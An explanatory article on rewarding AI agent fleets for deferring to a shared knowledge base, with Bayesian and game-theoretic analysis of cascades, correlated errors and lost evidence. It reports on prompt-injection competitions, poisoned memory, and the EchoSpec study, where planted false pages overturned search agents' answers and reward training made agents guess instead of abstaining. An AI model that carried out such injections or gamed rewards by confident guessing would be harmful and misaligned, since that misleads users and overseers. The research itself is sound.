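# Rewarding AI agents for deferring to a shared knowledge base: cascades, correlated errors and lost local evidence

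## What a fleet, a shared knowledge base and a reward for deference are

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to work through a task in steps, such as searching records, reading a log, changing a setting and reporting back. Companies now run *agent fleets*, which are large numbers of agents doing similar jobs for one operator, such as answering customers, reviewing code or finding out why a server failed. The agents in a fleet are often copies of a single model and differ in little besides their tasks.

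A fleet usually works from a *shared knowledge base*, a store of facts, procedures or past findings that every agent reads and treats as authoritative, so that each agent doesn't have to work everything out afresh. Each agent also has *local evidence*, which is what it observes in its own task and the others do not, such as an odd reading on one machine or a customer's account of what happened. Economists who study herding call this a private signal. *Deference* means acting on the knowledge base's answer, or repeating it, even when local evidence favors a different answer.

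Deference is often sensible, since a well-kept procedure rests on more experience than a single reading does. But agents can come to defer too much if the rewards developers train them on, or the scores used to choose between versions of an agent, favour agreement. A *deference incentive* is any feature of reward, grading or cost that favours matching the knowledge base more than its accuracy warrants.

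### How agents read the store and write to it

A language model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context, the text it reads when producing the next step. Entries in a shared knowledge base must therefore be added to that context before an agent can use them. One way is retrieval, in which the agent sends a search query and gets passages back. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent, built at the company T-Tech, that does this with a plain word search over twelve files. The other way is to put entries straight into the prompt before the agent starts.

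Many entries are written procedures. Maintenance teams call them runbooks, and customer-service teams call them standard operating procedures, which *Beyond IVR* (2026) defines as workflows that prescribe the order of steps, the checks and the handling of exceptions. Following a procedure can require an agent to act against the wishes of the person in the conversation. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests support agents using 698 documents written for an imaginary bank. In one case, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it.

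Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for keeping online services running, uses both routes. According to Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*, it searches past incidents, uploaded runbooks and users' saved facts all at once, and it begins every conversation with a summary file of about 2,000 characters already in its prompt. Microsoft describes it as a single agent, but a customer's conversations run separately and draw on the same files, so they count as a fleet here.

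After a conversation has been inactive for half an hour, the agent also reviews it and indexes the symptoms, the cause, and the steps that worked and those that did not, so that later runs can find them. In a Microsoft tutorial, users ask the agent to turn a finished investigation into a runbook and save it to the knowledge base. *Write-back* means saving agents' outputs to the store, where other agents later read them.

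People cannot review all of an agent fleet's work. A Microsoft employee recalled a stage at which one agent handled ten thousand investigations a week and engineers could review fifty (sanchitmehta, 2026, *The Agent that investigates itself*). The load has since grown to tens of thousands. The employee also described stale entries as an unsolved problem. When two sessions write conflicting patterns to one debugging file, the model has to reconcile them, and an old entry can mislead once the service it describes has changed.

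GitHub (2026) gave the agents in Copilot, its coding assistant, a tool for storing shared memories. Each memory consists of a fact, a reason for keeping it and citations to the lines of code that support it. If the agent that reviews code notices that a version number must match in three files, it can store that, and the agent that writes code will later find the memory in its prompt. GitHub instructs agents to check the cited lines before they use a memory, and encourages them to store a corrected version if the code contradicts it. This design gives the code priority over the shared memory. GitHub also deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days. When GitHub planted false memories with bad citations, agents caught them across all its test cases. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without.

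Tencent's Team Memory, new in August 2026, serves agents from several makers at once. Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026) lists four kinds of entry: past conversations, a wiki made from project documents, a map of the code, and "Skills", which are procedures drawn from successful work. For example, a successful troubleshooting session can become a Skill that other agents reuse. A console shows the source, version and usage of each entry, and each agent receives the entries that fit its role. Kerner (2026) reported in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* that new entries stay private until someone shares them. Kerner found nothing in Tencent's documentation on how to correct or retire a fact that other agents have already read and reused, or on what happens when two agents' memories conflict.

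Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a shared store that keeps memories as ordinary files, which several agents can open. A log records which agent and session each memory came from. This provides part of a claim's *lineage*, the record of which source it came from and which other claims are copies of it. Access is read-and-write by default, but an operator can make a company-wide store read-only.

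### Open and hidden rewards for deference

An open deference incentive explicitly rewards agreement with the supplied text. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, asked an evaluator model whether each answer had support in the context "regardless of whether it seems factually correct", and made the evaluator's probability of a yes part of the reward. The grader in *LongRM* (2025) is told to use no outside knowledge and scores a response from 0 to 10 on key clues from a document. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a system for medical questions, a correct answer earns its accuracy reward only if the retrieved text supports the claims behind it. Developers have good reason to use these rewards, because models make things up and checking an answer against a document is far easier than checking it against the world.

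Compliance checks test whether an agent's actions follow the rules, much as grounding scores test whether its statements are supported by the source text. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, checks the outcome of the case separately from the process, which covers the order of steps, permissions and confirmations, so an agent can reach the right outcome and still fail on process.

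Hidden incentives nominally reward something else, usually correctness or speed, but the grading method also rewards agreement with the knowledge base. This probably happens most often through the answer key. In *KARL* (2026), a method for training agents that search documents, a model explores a collection of documents and writes questions with reference answers drawn from them. Other agents then attempt the questions, and the grader marks them against those answers, so an answer counts as correct if the documents support it. Shi and colleagues grade by the final state of the bank's database, and the expected state also follows from the written rules. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) audits the expected behaviour itself. Its prompt treats any step that the policy neither states nor necessarily implies as an "invented act", and therefore a violation, so an answer key that passes the audit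 excludes such steps even when they are sensible.

Pressure to finish fast is the other hidden reward for deference. Shi and colleagues argue that developers should measure agents by how much time and how many tool calls they use, as well as by whether they succeed. That is reasonable when a customer is waiting, but it penalizes an agent for checking an entry against its own case, which takes more calls than copying the entry.

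The T-Tech reward contains most of these forms at once. Slightly simplified, it is

reward = min(1, *p*(0.3 + 0.7*c*) + 0.2*pq*) × rule factor × length factor

| Part | What it pays for | Form |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | How well the evidence the agent retrieved supports the claims in its answer | Open |
| *q* | The share of the relevant knowledge-base sections that the agent retrieved | Open |
| Rule factor | Keeping to the support rules; it falls from 1 towards 0.4 as violations mount | Open |
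| *c* | Covering what a human operator told the customer, counting only claims that the knowledge base or the records confirm | Hidden |
| Length factor | Staying within 5,000 tokens (word fragments) of generated text | Hidden |

If an agent retrieves every relevant section (*q* = 1) and gives an answer with full support (*p* = 1) that covers half of the confirmed claims (*c* = 0.5), the reward is 0.65 + 0.2 = 0.85. Breaking one mandatory rule lowers the rule factor to 0.7 and the reward to about 0.6. If the agent instead generates 10,000 tokens over several calls of moderate length, the length factor is 0.25 and the reward is about 0.21.

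T-Tech added the *q* term because in earlier training runs the agent had nearly stopped consulting the knowledge base and was answering from memorised patterns. The filter on *c* has a similar motive. When Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from operators' replies, the knowledge base and records fully supported 74.8% of them. The agent gets no coverage for a claim from the remaining quarter, even if the claim is true. The grounding term counts records about the particular customer as evidence, so it does not reward following the knowledge base alone. The judge that T-Tech used to compare versions of the agent does not count the customer's own words as evidence.

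Whether any of these features is strictly a deference incentive depends on how good the knowledge base is. If the knowledge base is flawless, a grounding score tied to it just rewards accuracy. The general case is easier to reason about with a single number, the *agreement weight* (*w*), which is the share of an agent's reward that depends on matching the knowledge base. The rest depends on being correct. At *w* = 0.3, an agent gets 0.3 for matching, 0.7 for being correct, and the full 1 for doing both. Real rewards don't come with a stated *w*, and T-Tech's formula shows how complicated it would be for an operator to estimate one.

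### 200 agents and one repair procedure

Suppose an operator runs 200 maintenance agents, each looking after one machine of the same make. All the machines develop the same fault. There are two possible repairs, such as replacing a valve or recalibrating a sensor, and exactly one cures the fault, the same one on every machine. The shared knowledge base has a single entry for this fault, which gives the procedure for one of the two repairs. The entry is right with probability 0.9. It could be wrong because, for example, the manufacturer changed a part after someone wrote it.

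Each agent also inspects its own machine, and its observation points to the right repair with probability 0.7. The observations are independent given which repair is right, so a misleading observation on one machine does not make a misleading observation on another more likely.

An agent's observation will disagree with the entry with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. The agent can then defer, or it can *override*, which means acting against the knowledge base because of local evidence. Either way, it can file a *conflict report*, a record that its evidence disagreed with the entry. Comparing 0.9 with 0.7 shows which action is better for a single agent.

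The fleet as a whole observes far more than any one agent. About 60 of the 200 observations will contradict the entry if it is right, and about 140 will if it is wrong. Chance typically moves those counts by only six or seven, so anyone who could read all 200 observations could almost always tell whether the entry is right.

The example leaves out two problems that real fleets can have. An entry can be right in general but wrong for one unusual machine, and copies of one model may well misread the same gauge in the same way.

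### Cascades, correlated errors and lost signals

Rewarding deference in such a fleet can do harm in three ways. An *information cascade* is a run of decisions in which each agent acts the same way whatever its own evidence, so the others learn nothing from its action. Write-back can start a cascade because later agents read earlier agents' repairs as if they were findings. Correlated errors are mistakes that agents make on the same cases, so the fleet fails all at once rather than a few agents at a time. The *error correlation* (ρ) measures this from 0, when agents err independently, to 1, when they always err together. Lost signals are local observations that never reach anyone else, because an agent that follows the entry and files no conflict report leaves no record of what it observed.

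The three often occur together, but errors can be correlated without any cascade. If all 200 agents read a wrong entry in the same minute and follow it, they all carry out the same wrong repair without having seen what any other agent did. Agents can also make the same choice without reading a shared entry. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a trial in which 30 agents built on one model came online at the same time to write a game, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic attributes such coincidences to agents sharing a model, a context and the software around them.

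Agents' observations can be lost even when every repair is right. If the entry is correct and every agent defers to it, about 60 agents have seen evidence against it that they don't report. This does no harm until the entry is wrong, when 140 agents stay silent in the same way. Evidence can also be lost without a written store. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all held favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual members held showed that the other was right. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%.

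## Working out when an agent should follow the knowledge base

When an agent's inspection and the shared knowledge base point to different repairs, the agent has to work out which is stronger evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives an exact answer for the 200 maintenance agents because the example specifies how reliable the entry and the observations are.

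### Adding up the evidence

The calculation is easiest in odds. Before an agent inspects its machine, the entry is right with probability 0.9, so the odds in its favor are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. A contrary observation turns up with probability 0.3 if the entry is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, so seeing one multiplies the odds by 3/7. An observation that agrees with the entry multiplies them by 7/3. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The entry contributes ln 9 = 2.20, and each observation adds or subtracts ln(7/3) = 0.85:

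log-odds that the entry is right = 2.20 + 0.85 × (agreeing observations − contrary observations)

The agent should follow the entry while this total is above zero and override it when the total falls below zero. After one contrary observation the total is 1.35, which means the entry is still 79% likely to be right. After two the probability is 62%, and after three it is 41%, so the agent should override. Only the net number matters, so four contrary observations and one that agrees have the same effect as three contrary ones. The observations must also be independent, so three readings from the same faulty gauge count as one.

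Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that, for combining independent sources on a question with two possible answers, no method is more accurate than a vote in which each source's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) restates this result. A source that is right half the time gets no weight. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that, given independence, each weight depends only on that source's own reliability. In the example, the entry carries as much weight as about 2.6 observations.

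An operator rarely knows these reliabilities and has to estimate them from past outcomes, so the threshold depends on the estimates. If the entry is right only 80% of the time, a net two contrary observations are enough to override it, while an entry that is right 95% of the time takes four. The quality of the observation matters just as much. An agent with a test that is right 95% of the time should override a 90% reliable entry on that test alone, since ln 19 = 2.94 is more than ln 9 = 2.20. It therefore makes sense for GitHub to tell its coding agents to trust the code over a stored memory, because reading the cited line is a much better test than one ambiguous sign on a machine.

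### Acting on the entry and reporting against it

Each agent in the example makes only one observation, so the rule tells all 200 to carry out the entry's repair whatever they observe. Other policies would give the fleet very different results:

| Policy | Average wrong repairs, out of 200 | How the errors fall |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent follows its own observation | 60 | About 60 every time |
| Each agent follows the entry | 20 | None nine times in ten, all 200 the other time |
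| Each agent makes three independent observations and overrides if all three contradict the entry | 18 | About 5 if the entry is right, about 131 if it is wrong |
| The agents pool one observation each, and all carry out the repair that most of them favor | Almost none | All 200 wrong about twice in a billion |

Following the entry is far better on average than following one's own observation, but agents who follow it are all wrong at the same time. If all 200 agents defer and stay silent, they are all wrong 10% of the time, while a pooled vote would be wrong less than once in a million. A majority of only nine observations is right 90.1% of the time, about as often as the entry, and combining those nine with the entry by the log-odds rule cuts the error rate from 10% to about 5%.

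So a single observation can't change what the agent making it should do, but it is quite useful to the rest of the fleet. An operator can benefit from both the entry and the observation by treating acting and reporting as separate decisions. The agent carries out the entry's repair, because that is its best option, and also files a conflict report, because someone who reads many such reports can find out that the entry is wrong.

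An agent's report should contain what it observed, not what it concluded. Suppose the entry is wrong, and about 140 of 200 agents have observations that contradict it. After correctly taking the entry into account, those agents still think it is 79% likely to be right, and the other 60 think it is 95% likely. Their average confidence in the entry is 84%, and all 200 would vote for the wrong repair. Each conclusion already takes the entry into account, so averaging the conclusions counts the entry 200 times.

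*Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* illustrates the same mistake with a coin. Two people each start out 80% sure that the coin is fair, and both know that an unfair one would land heads 75% of the time. One flips five heads and should become 65% sure that the coin is unfair. The other flips four heads and a tail and should become 39% sure. The average is 52%, but someone who knew all ten flips should be 83% sure, more than either of them. The two can avoid the mistake by sharing their likelihood ratios, meaning how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other.

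In the fleet that ratio is always either 7/3 or 3/7, so a report only needs to include the machine's name and whether the observation agreed with the entry. Keeping reports short matters because, according to Anthropic, passing context to another agent takes about as much work as acting on it. The operator also needs to know how many agents made inspections, because sixty contrary observations support the entry if there were 200 inspections but are strong evidence against it if there were 80.

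### The case for deferring

Acting on the entry is still usually the better choice, because when it conflicts with a single observation, the entry is right about four times in five. Extra checking improves an individual agent's accuracy only slightly. If every agent made three independent observations, the fleet would carry out 600 inspections to raise its accuracy from 90% to 91%. Where an inspection means taking a machine out of service or making many more calls to a language model, most operators would reasonably decide against it.

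Fleets also gain from acting consistently. If every machine has had the same repair, later technicians know what to expect, and mistakes are easier to trace and undo. The log-odds rule can allow for this. If a mistaken override does three times as much harm as mistaken deference, the agent should require an extra ln 3 = 1.10 in log-odds of contrary evidence, which raises the requirement from three net contrary observations to four.

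Some rules are useful mostly because everyone follows them. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly flooded the system with automatic requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic suggests, as one fix, a central forum where agents agree on protocols, though its success would depend on how operators prompt the agents and how readily the model cooperates. An agent that broke such a protocol because its own queue looked clear could make it fail for the others.

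Security is another reason to defer. Local evidence often includes text that outsiders can write, such as emails, web pages and comments in code. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions for the agent in that text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The contestants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in real use.

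Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time when allowed 15 attempts, which is still a risk for a fleet that reads thousands of outside documents a day. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a researcher at OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

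The possibility of planted evidence limits how much an agent can learn from its own machine. Suppose that, with probability *f*, an attacker controls everything the agent observes there and makes all of it contradict the entry. Even if the entry is right, the agent will see only contrary evidence with probability at least *f*. Such evidence, however much of it there is, can shift the odds by a factor of at most 1/*f*. Overturning odds of 9 to 1 in the entry's favor takes a factor of more than 9, so if *f* is above one in nine, nothing the agent observes on its own machine can justify an override. Reports from other machines still can, provided the attacker doesn't control those too.

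Operators can't count on agents to spot the deception themselves. Anthropic had a listening agent make decisions from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the rate of lying rose, the Mythos 5 model stayed right about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Making agents more suspicious in general would not solve this. Anthropic notes that they also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a lone colleague who holds the decisive fact. Conflict reports ease this trade-off a little, since an agent can pass on an observation without trusting it enough to act on it.

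The security argument depends on the store being harder to tamper with than the agents' surroundings, because a false entry misleads all 200 agents, while a note planted on one machine misleads only one. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four kinds of attack that research teams demonstrated within about ten days in July 2026.

### Whether an authority's word replaces one's own reasons

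Philosophers have long debated a version of this question about people and experts. Joseph Raz argued that a political authority's directive replaces the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea, called preemption, from action to belief. On her view, an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces her other reasons instead of simply adding to them. She is justified in deferring this way when she carefully judges that she will do better by believing the authority than by working things out herself. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, Baril notes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so a well-kept knowledge base could presumably be one too.

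Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) sets out and then rejects the main argument for preemption, which comes from Raz. Suppose a person gives an expert's opinion extra weight but sometimes still sides with her own. She makes mistakes at the expert's rate when she ends up agreeing with the expert and at her own, higher rate when she doesn't, so she would do better to follow the expert every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment on guessing which of two lights will flash. When green flashes 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only 75% of the time and are right about 62% of the time.

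The argument holds for an agent with a single observation, because weighing the evidence and always deferring lead to the same action. It fails for an agent with three observations. The entry is right 90% of the time across all cases, but only 41% of the time when three independent observations contradict it. Raz's version explicitly assumes that "there is no other relevant information available", which is not true when the agent has local evidence.

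Lackey similarly names policies that would beat perfect obedience, such as following the expert unless the advice is highly doubtful. A person can recognize doubtful advice only by using the background evidence that preemption requires her to set aside. Lackey also argues that always following an expert doesn't require preemption, because the expert's word might outweigh everything else each time. She sees experts as advisors, whose word people should weigh as a jury weighs expert testimony.

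One of her objections applies especially well to fleets. Someone who loses faith in an authority after relying on it for years has little other evidence to use, because they had no reason to collect or consider any. A fleet that defers to an entry and files no conflict reports will be in the same position when its operator begins to doubt that entry.

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends preemption but limits it in a way that removes much of the disagreement. An expert has usually considered whatever evidence a layperson has, so a layperson who adds that evidence to the expert's verdict is likely to count it twice or weigh it badly. This reasoning applies only if the layperson has no reason to think she knows something the expert doesn't. One exception Grundmann gives is a new observation. An astrophysicist can predict a comet's return far better than a layperson can, but is no better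 at seeing that it has arrived.

Grundmann and Lackey should both want the agent to use its local evidence, such as a visible crack in a valve, because the engineers who wrote the entry never saw this machine and could not have taken the crack into account. They differ over the agent's general knowledge. An agent may have learned in training that faults of this kind usually come from a valve. If the engineers knew that too, Grundmann would have the agent give its own knowledge no weight against theirs, while Lackey would have the agent weigh it. The practical difference is probably small, because evidence the engineers already took into account also adds little in a Bayesian calculation.

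Keren argues in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) that authority over belief works differently from authority over action, and that Zagzebski was wrong to model the first on the second. Zagzebski's own example of a red light suggests why the difference matters. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops without weighing how late she is, but she doesn't have to believe that any traffic is coming. An operator can likewise require agents to act on an entry while leaving them free to doubt it and record their doubts.

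### When the rule gives a different answer

The advice to follow the entry over one or two contrary observations depends on the numbers in the example, which change under three common conditions.

The first is the entry's age. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that a design change switches which repair is right. An entry that starts out 90% likely to be right falls to 82% after two months, when it can be overridden if observations against it outnumber those for it by two. After seven months it is at 69%, slightly worse than a single observation, so every agent should act on what it observes, even though the text of the entry has not changed. Grundmann makes the related point that Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in ancient times but would not be one today with only the evidence he had then. An operator who knows how often the equipment changes can lower an entry's assumed reliability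 as it ages, instead of waiting for failures to show that it is out of date.

Differences between sites can also make an entry unreliable, even if it is new and accurate on average. Suppose one machine in ten has a redesigned part. The entry is right for 95% of the ordinary machines and 45% of the redesigned ones, which averages 90%. An agent that knows its machine has the new part should override the entry after one contrary observation. Pooling is less useful here too, because 180 reports from ordinary machines reveal little about the redesigned ones and would outvote the 20 reports from those machines in a simple majority. Conflict reports therefore need to record features that might make a machine unusual, so that someone can count the unusual machines separately.

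If the contrary observations share a flaw, though, there is more reason to keep the entry. Grundmann gives the example of someone who sees red objects and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. Further sightings of red, by that person or anyone else in the room, add no evidence about the real color. Copies of one model are prone to this, since Anthropic found that agents in similar situations tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where all 200 agents read a gauge in the same way, 200 contrary observations carry the weight of one, 0.85, and the entry's 2.20 should prevail. An operator who treated them as independent would discard the entry with near certainty, and would be wrong to do so about four times in five. A check that doesn't share the flaw, such as a technician's visit or a different kind of sensor, is then worth far more. If it is right 95% of the time, it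 carries a weight of 2.94, more than the entry's 2.20 and more than three times the weight of all 200 readings.

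## Working out what the reward pays agents to do

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. If the reward depends only on correctness, training pushes agents towards the log-odds rule. If it also depends on matching the entry, training pushes them towards a different rule, which an operator can work out in advance.

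### How the agreement weight moves the threshold

Suppose an agent earns 1 − *w* for carrying out the right repair and *w* for carrying out the one in the entry. Let *p* be the probability that the entry is right, given everything the agent has observed. The expected rewards are:

following the entry: *w* + (1 − *w*)*p*

overriding it: (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)

Following the entry therefore pays at least as well whenever

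*p* ≥ (1 − 2*w*) / (2(1 − *w*))

The threshold is 50% when *w* = 0, as it should be, but falls to 37.5% when *w* = 0.2. The agent then gets more reward by following some entries that are probably wrong.

The rule is simpler in odds. The agent should follow the entry as long as the odds in its favor are at least 1 − 2*w*. This is how it would act if a mistaken override did 1/(1 − 2*w*) times as much harm as mistaken deference. Operators can use this ratio to check a proposed weight. If a mistaken override does three times as much harm, *w* = 1/3 is reasonable. If both mistakes do equal harm, any positive *w* is a deference incentive.

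| Agreement weight | Agent overrides when the entry's probability is below | Net contrary observations before it overrides | Implied harm of a mistaken override, relative to mistaken deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 37.5% | 4 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 16.7% | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 or more | Never | No number is enough | Unlimited |

At *w* = 0.5, an agent that is certain the entry is wrong earns as much by following it as by overriding it. Above 0.5 it earns more by following.

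Weights below about 0.15 make no difference in this example, because observations come in whole numbers and three are still enough. Small weights do more harm when the local evidence is good or the entry is old. If an agent has a test that is right 95% of the time and the test contradicts the entry, the entry is wrong about two times in three, yet at *w* = 0.3 the agent still gets more reward by following the entry. If all 200 agents ignore such a test, the average number of wrong repairs doubles from 10 to 20, and the agents all make them together when the entry is wrong.

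A similar problem arises as an entry ages. Suppose the right repair has a 5% chance of switching each month. Without a weight on deference, an agent that sees one contrary observation can expect more reward from overriding the entry from the seventh month on. A weight of 0.2 delays this to the fifteenth month, when the entry is right only 58% of the time.

The same formula covers one of the hidden incentives. Suppose the grader marks 40% of training tasks against answers from the knowledge base and the other 60% against what actually happened, and the agent can't tell which are which. Its expected reward is then the same as with *w* = 0.4. Once at least half the tasks are marked against the knowledge base, overriding it can't give the agent a higher expected reward than deferring, however strong the local evidence.

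### Why an agent that pays for checking doesn't check

Setting *w* to zero removes the distortion but doesn't give the agent a reason to inspect its machine. Since a single observation can't change which repair it should carry out, the agent's expected reward is 0.9 with or without the inspection. If the reward penalizes inspection at all, for example through the tokens or time it uses, the best policy is to copy the entry without inspecting the machine.

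A series of inspections can change the agent's action. The agent's best plan is to keep inspecting only while the results so far count against the entry, and to override it once the evidence against it is strong enough. Even with this plan, the first inspection is worth making only if the penalty per inspection is less than about 1.8% of the reward for a correct repair. An agreement weight of 0.2 lowers that limit to 1.1%, and 0.4 lowers it to 0.3%. For an agent already at its token limit, T-Tech's length factor probably makes the penalty far larger than that.

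Inspections are worth much more to the fleet than to an individual agent. Pooling all 200 before any agent acts would prevent about 20 wrong repairs on average, or 0.1 per inspection. If an inspection uses resources worth, say, 5% of a correct repair, it is worthwhile for the fleet, but no individual agent will make it. Nor will an agent file a conflict report if writing one uses tokens and earns no reward.

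### When agents try to match one another

Many tasks ask for a number, such as a demand forecast or a temperature setting, and an agent can then lean towards the shared answer by degrees. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analyzed this case for people in an economy. Each person wants to choose an action close to an unknown quantity and also close to what everyone else chooses. The share of the payoff that depends on matching the others is *r*. Everyone sees the same public signal *y*, and each person also has a private signal *x*. The signals have precisions α and β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the noise. In equilibrium, each person chooses

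action = (α*y* + (1 − *r*)β*x*) / (α + (1 − *r*)β)

If *r* = 0, people weight the two signals in proportion to their precision, which is correct. A positive *r* reduces the weight on the private signal. Each person knows that the others have seen *y* but not what else they have seen, so *y* is the better guide to what the others will do, and the others reason the same way. With equally precise signals and *r* = 0.75, people give the public signal a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

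Morris and Shin measure the damage by the average squared distance from the truth. They leave out the matching part of the payoff because, in their model, whatever one person gains by matching others better, someone else loses. The expected squared error is

(α + (1 − *r*)²β) / (α + (1 − *r*)β)²

Better private information always lowers this error. Better public information raises it when

α/β < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)

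which can happen only if *r* is above one half. People overreact to the public signal, so its errors have more influence than they deserve.

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that this result supports publishing information, although many readers had taken it as a warning against doing so. The right-hand side of the condition is at most 1/8, reached at *r* = 0.75, so more precise public information is harmful only if the public signal has over eight times the noise variance of a private one. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on data than any private agent. He also showed that a public signal is better than none whenever α is greater than (2*r* − 1)β, which is always true if the two signals are equally precise. With equal precision and *r* = 0.75, the squared error is 0.68, compared with 1 for private signals alone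 and 0.5 for the best possible weights, so overreaction loses about a third of the possible benefit.

Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted Svensson's conclusions but added a case in which the public source shares some of the agents' own error. With *r* = 0.5, a public signal that has half the noise but shares that error gives a squared error of about 0.39, compared with 0.35 for a noisier, independent signal. In Svensson's preferred benchmark, where the central bank averages the private signals, the more precise signal does help. An operator whose agents write the entries should consider which case is closer to its own, since copies of one model may well make the same error in the entry and in the inspection.

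Svensson's argument applies to most well-kept knowledge bases. The entry in the running example is worth about 2.6 observations. By a rough conversion, it would be worth less than an eighth of an observation only if it were right less than 53% of the time. But people in the model are rewarded for matching each other, whereas a deference incentive rewards agents for matching the entry itself. With squared-error scoring, this direct reward moves an agent's action a fraction *w* of the way from its best estimate to the entry. The agents then do worse than with no knowledge base unless α is greater than *w*β. This condition is stricter than Svensson's, though an entry worth 2.6 observations still meets it easily.

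The case against rewarding deference to a good entry rests less on average accuracy than on lost information and correlated errors. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) found in a wider class of models that when people gain from acting alike, their actions respond more to public information and the total of those actions becomes more volatile. An operator who needs the fleet's average to be right, as in a forecast of total demand, has even more reason to want private evidence included. Morris and Shin show that the ideal weight on private evidence for *n* agents is *n*β/(α + *n*β), because private errors tend to cancel and the public error doesn't. For 200 agents and an entry worth 2.6 observations, that weight is about 99%, compared with 28% for an agent trying only to be accurate itself.

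Economics also gives some support for deference. Morris and Shin's result assumes that matching has no value to the group, and models in which it does can reach different conclusions. On the crowded job queue in Anthropic's experiment, for example, a shared protocol would have helped everyone. Morris and Shin also note that when people give private information little weight, they have less reason to acquire it, which is the same as the checking problem.

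### How training affected agents that had to look for evidence

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) studied search agents, which are language models that choose their own queries and decide when to stop and answer. The agents searched 21 million Wikipedia passages, got three passages per query and could normally make up to four searches. Each question took several steps, such as finding out who an architect worked for and then when that person entered publishing. One identified page stated the answer to each question.

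To test the effect of repetition, Yang and colleagues left the original page in place and added up to eight short pages that stated the same wrong answer in different words, without support. Another version of the corpus used the same pages with the right answer instead, so an agent could not spot false pages by their style. Other versions duplicated the original page, edited it to give a new answer, or deleted it. When the page was deleted, the agent was supposed to abstain. The tests used 1,114 questions and false pages from two language models.

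Across five base models and seven agents that other researchers had trained and released, eight false pages overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that had been right on the unaltered corpus. A single false page overturned 29% to 48% for four of the agents. In one case, the eight pages stated that William Randolph Hearst entered publishing in 1890, while Hearst's own page gave 1887. The agent Search-R1 searched once, got three of the false pages and answered 1890. Eight copies of a true claim had an equally strong effect, raising accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%.

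Reinforcement learning made this somewhat worse. Search-R1's training rewarded only answers that exactly matched the key. With eight copies, it followed the false claim four to five percentage points more often than the model it started from, so most of the deference predated that training. The effect on abstention was much larger. Yang and colleagues trained a model with Search-R1's method and measured how often it abstained when the original page had been deleted. That rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps. An exact-match reward is zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward. However, all the models tested, including the starting model, abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often with the page deleted than with it in place.

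The false pages misled agents mainly by filling the top results, so that agents stopped before reaching the original. Agents found the original in 53–72% of the cases they had previously got right when there was one false page, and in 20–31% when there were eight. Agents that found the original despite eight false pages followed the false claim 25–34% of the time, no more often than with one false page, compared with 70–85% for agents that missed it. Agents thus weighed primary evidence fairly well once they had it, though not reliably.

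Forcing agents to search more helped only a little. Yang and colleagues made some agents search at least three times, but they still gave the false answer in 54–59% of cases. They tended to use the extra searches to look up the false answer. For example, when asked who wrote a song by Brandi Carlile, Search-R1 searched for the musician named on the false pages, found that he had worked with Carlile, and treated this as confirmation that he wrote the song.

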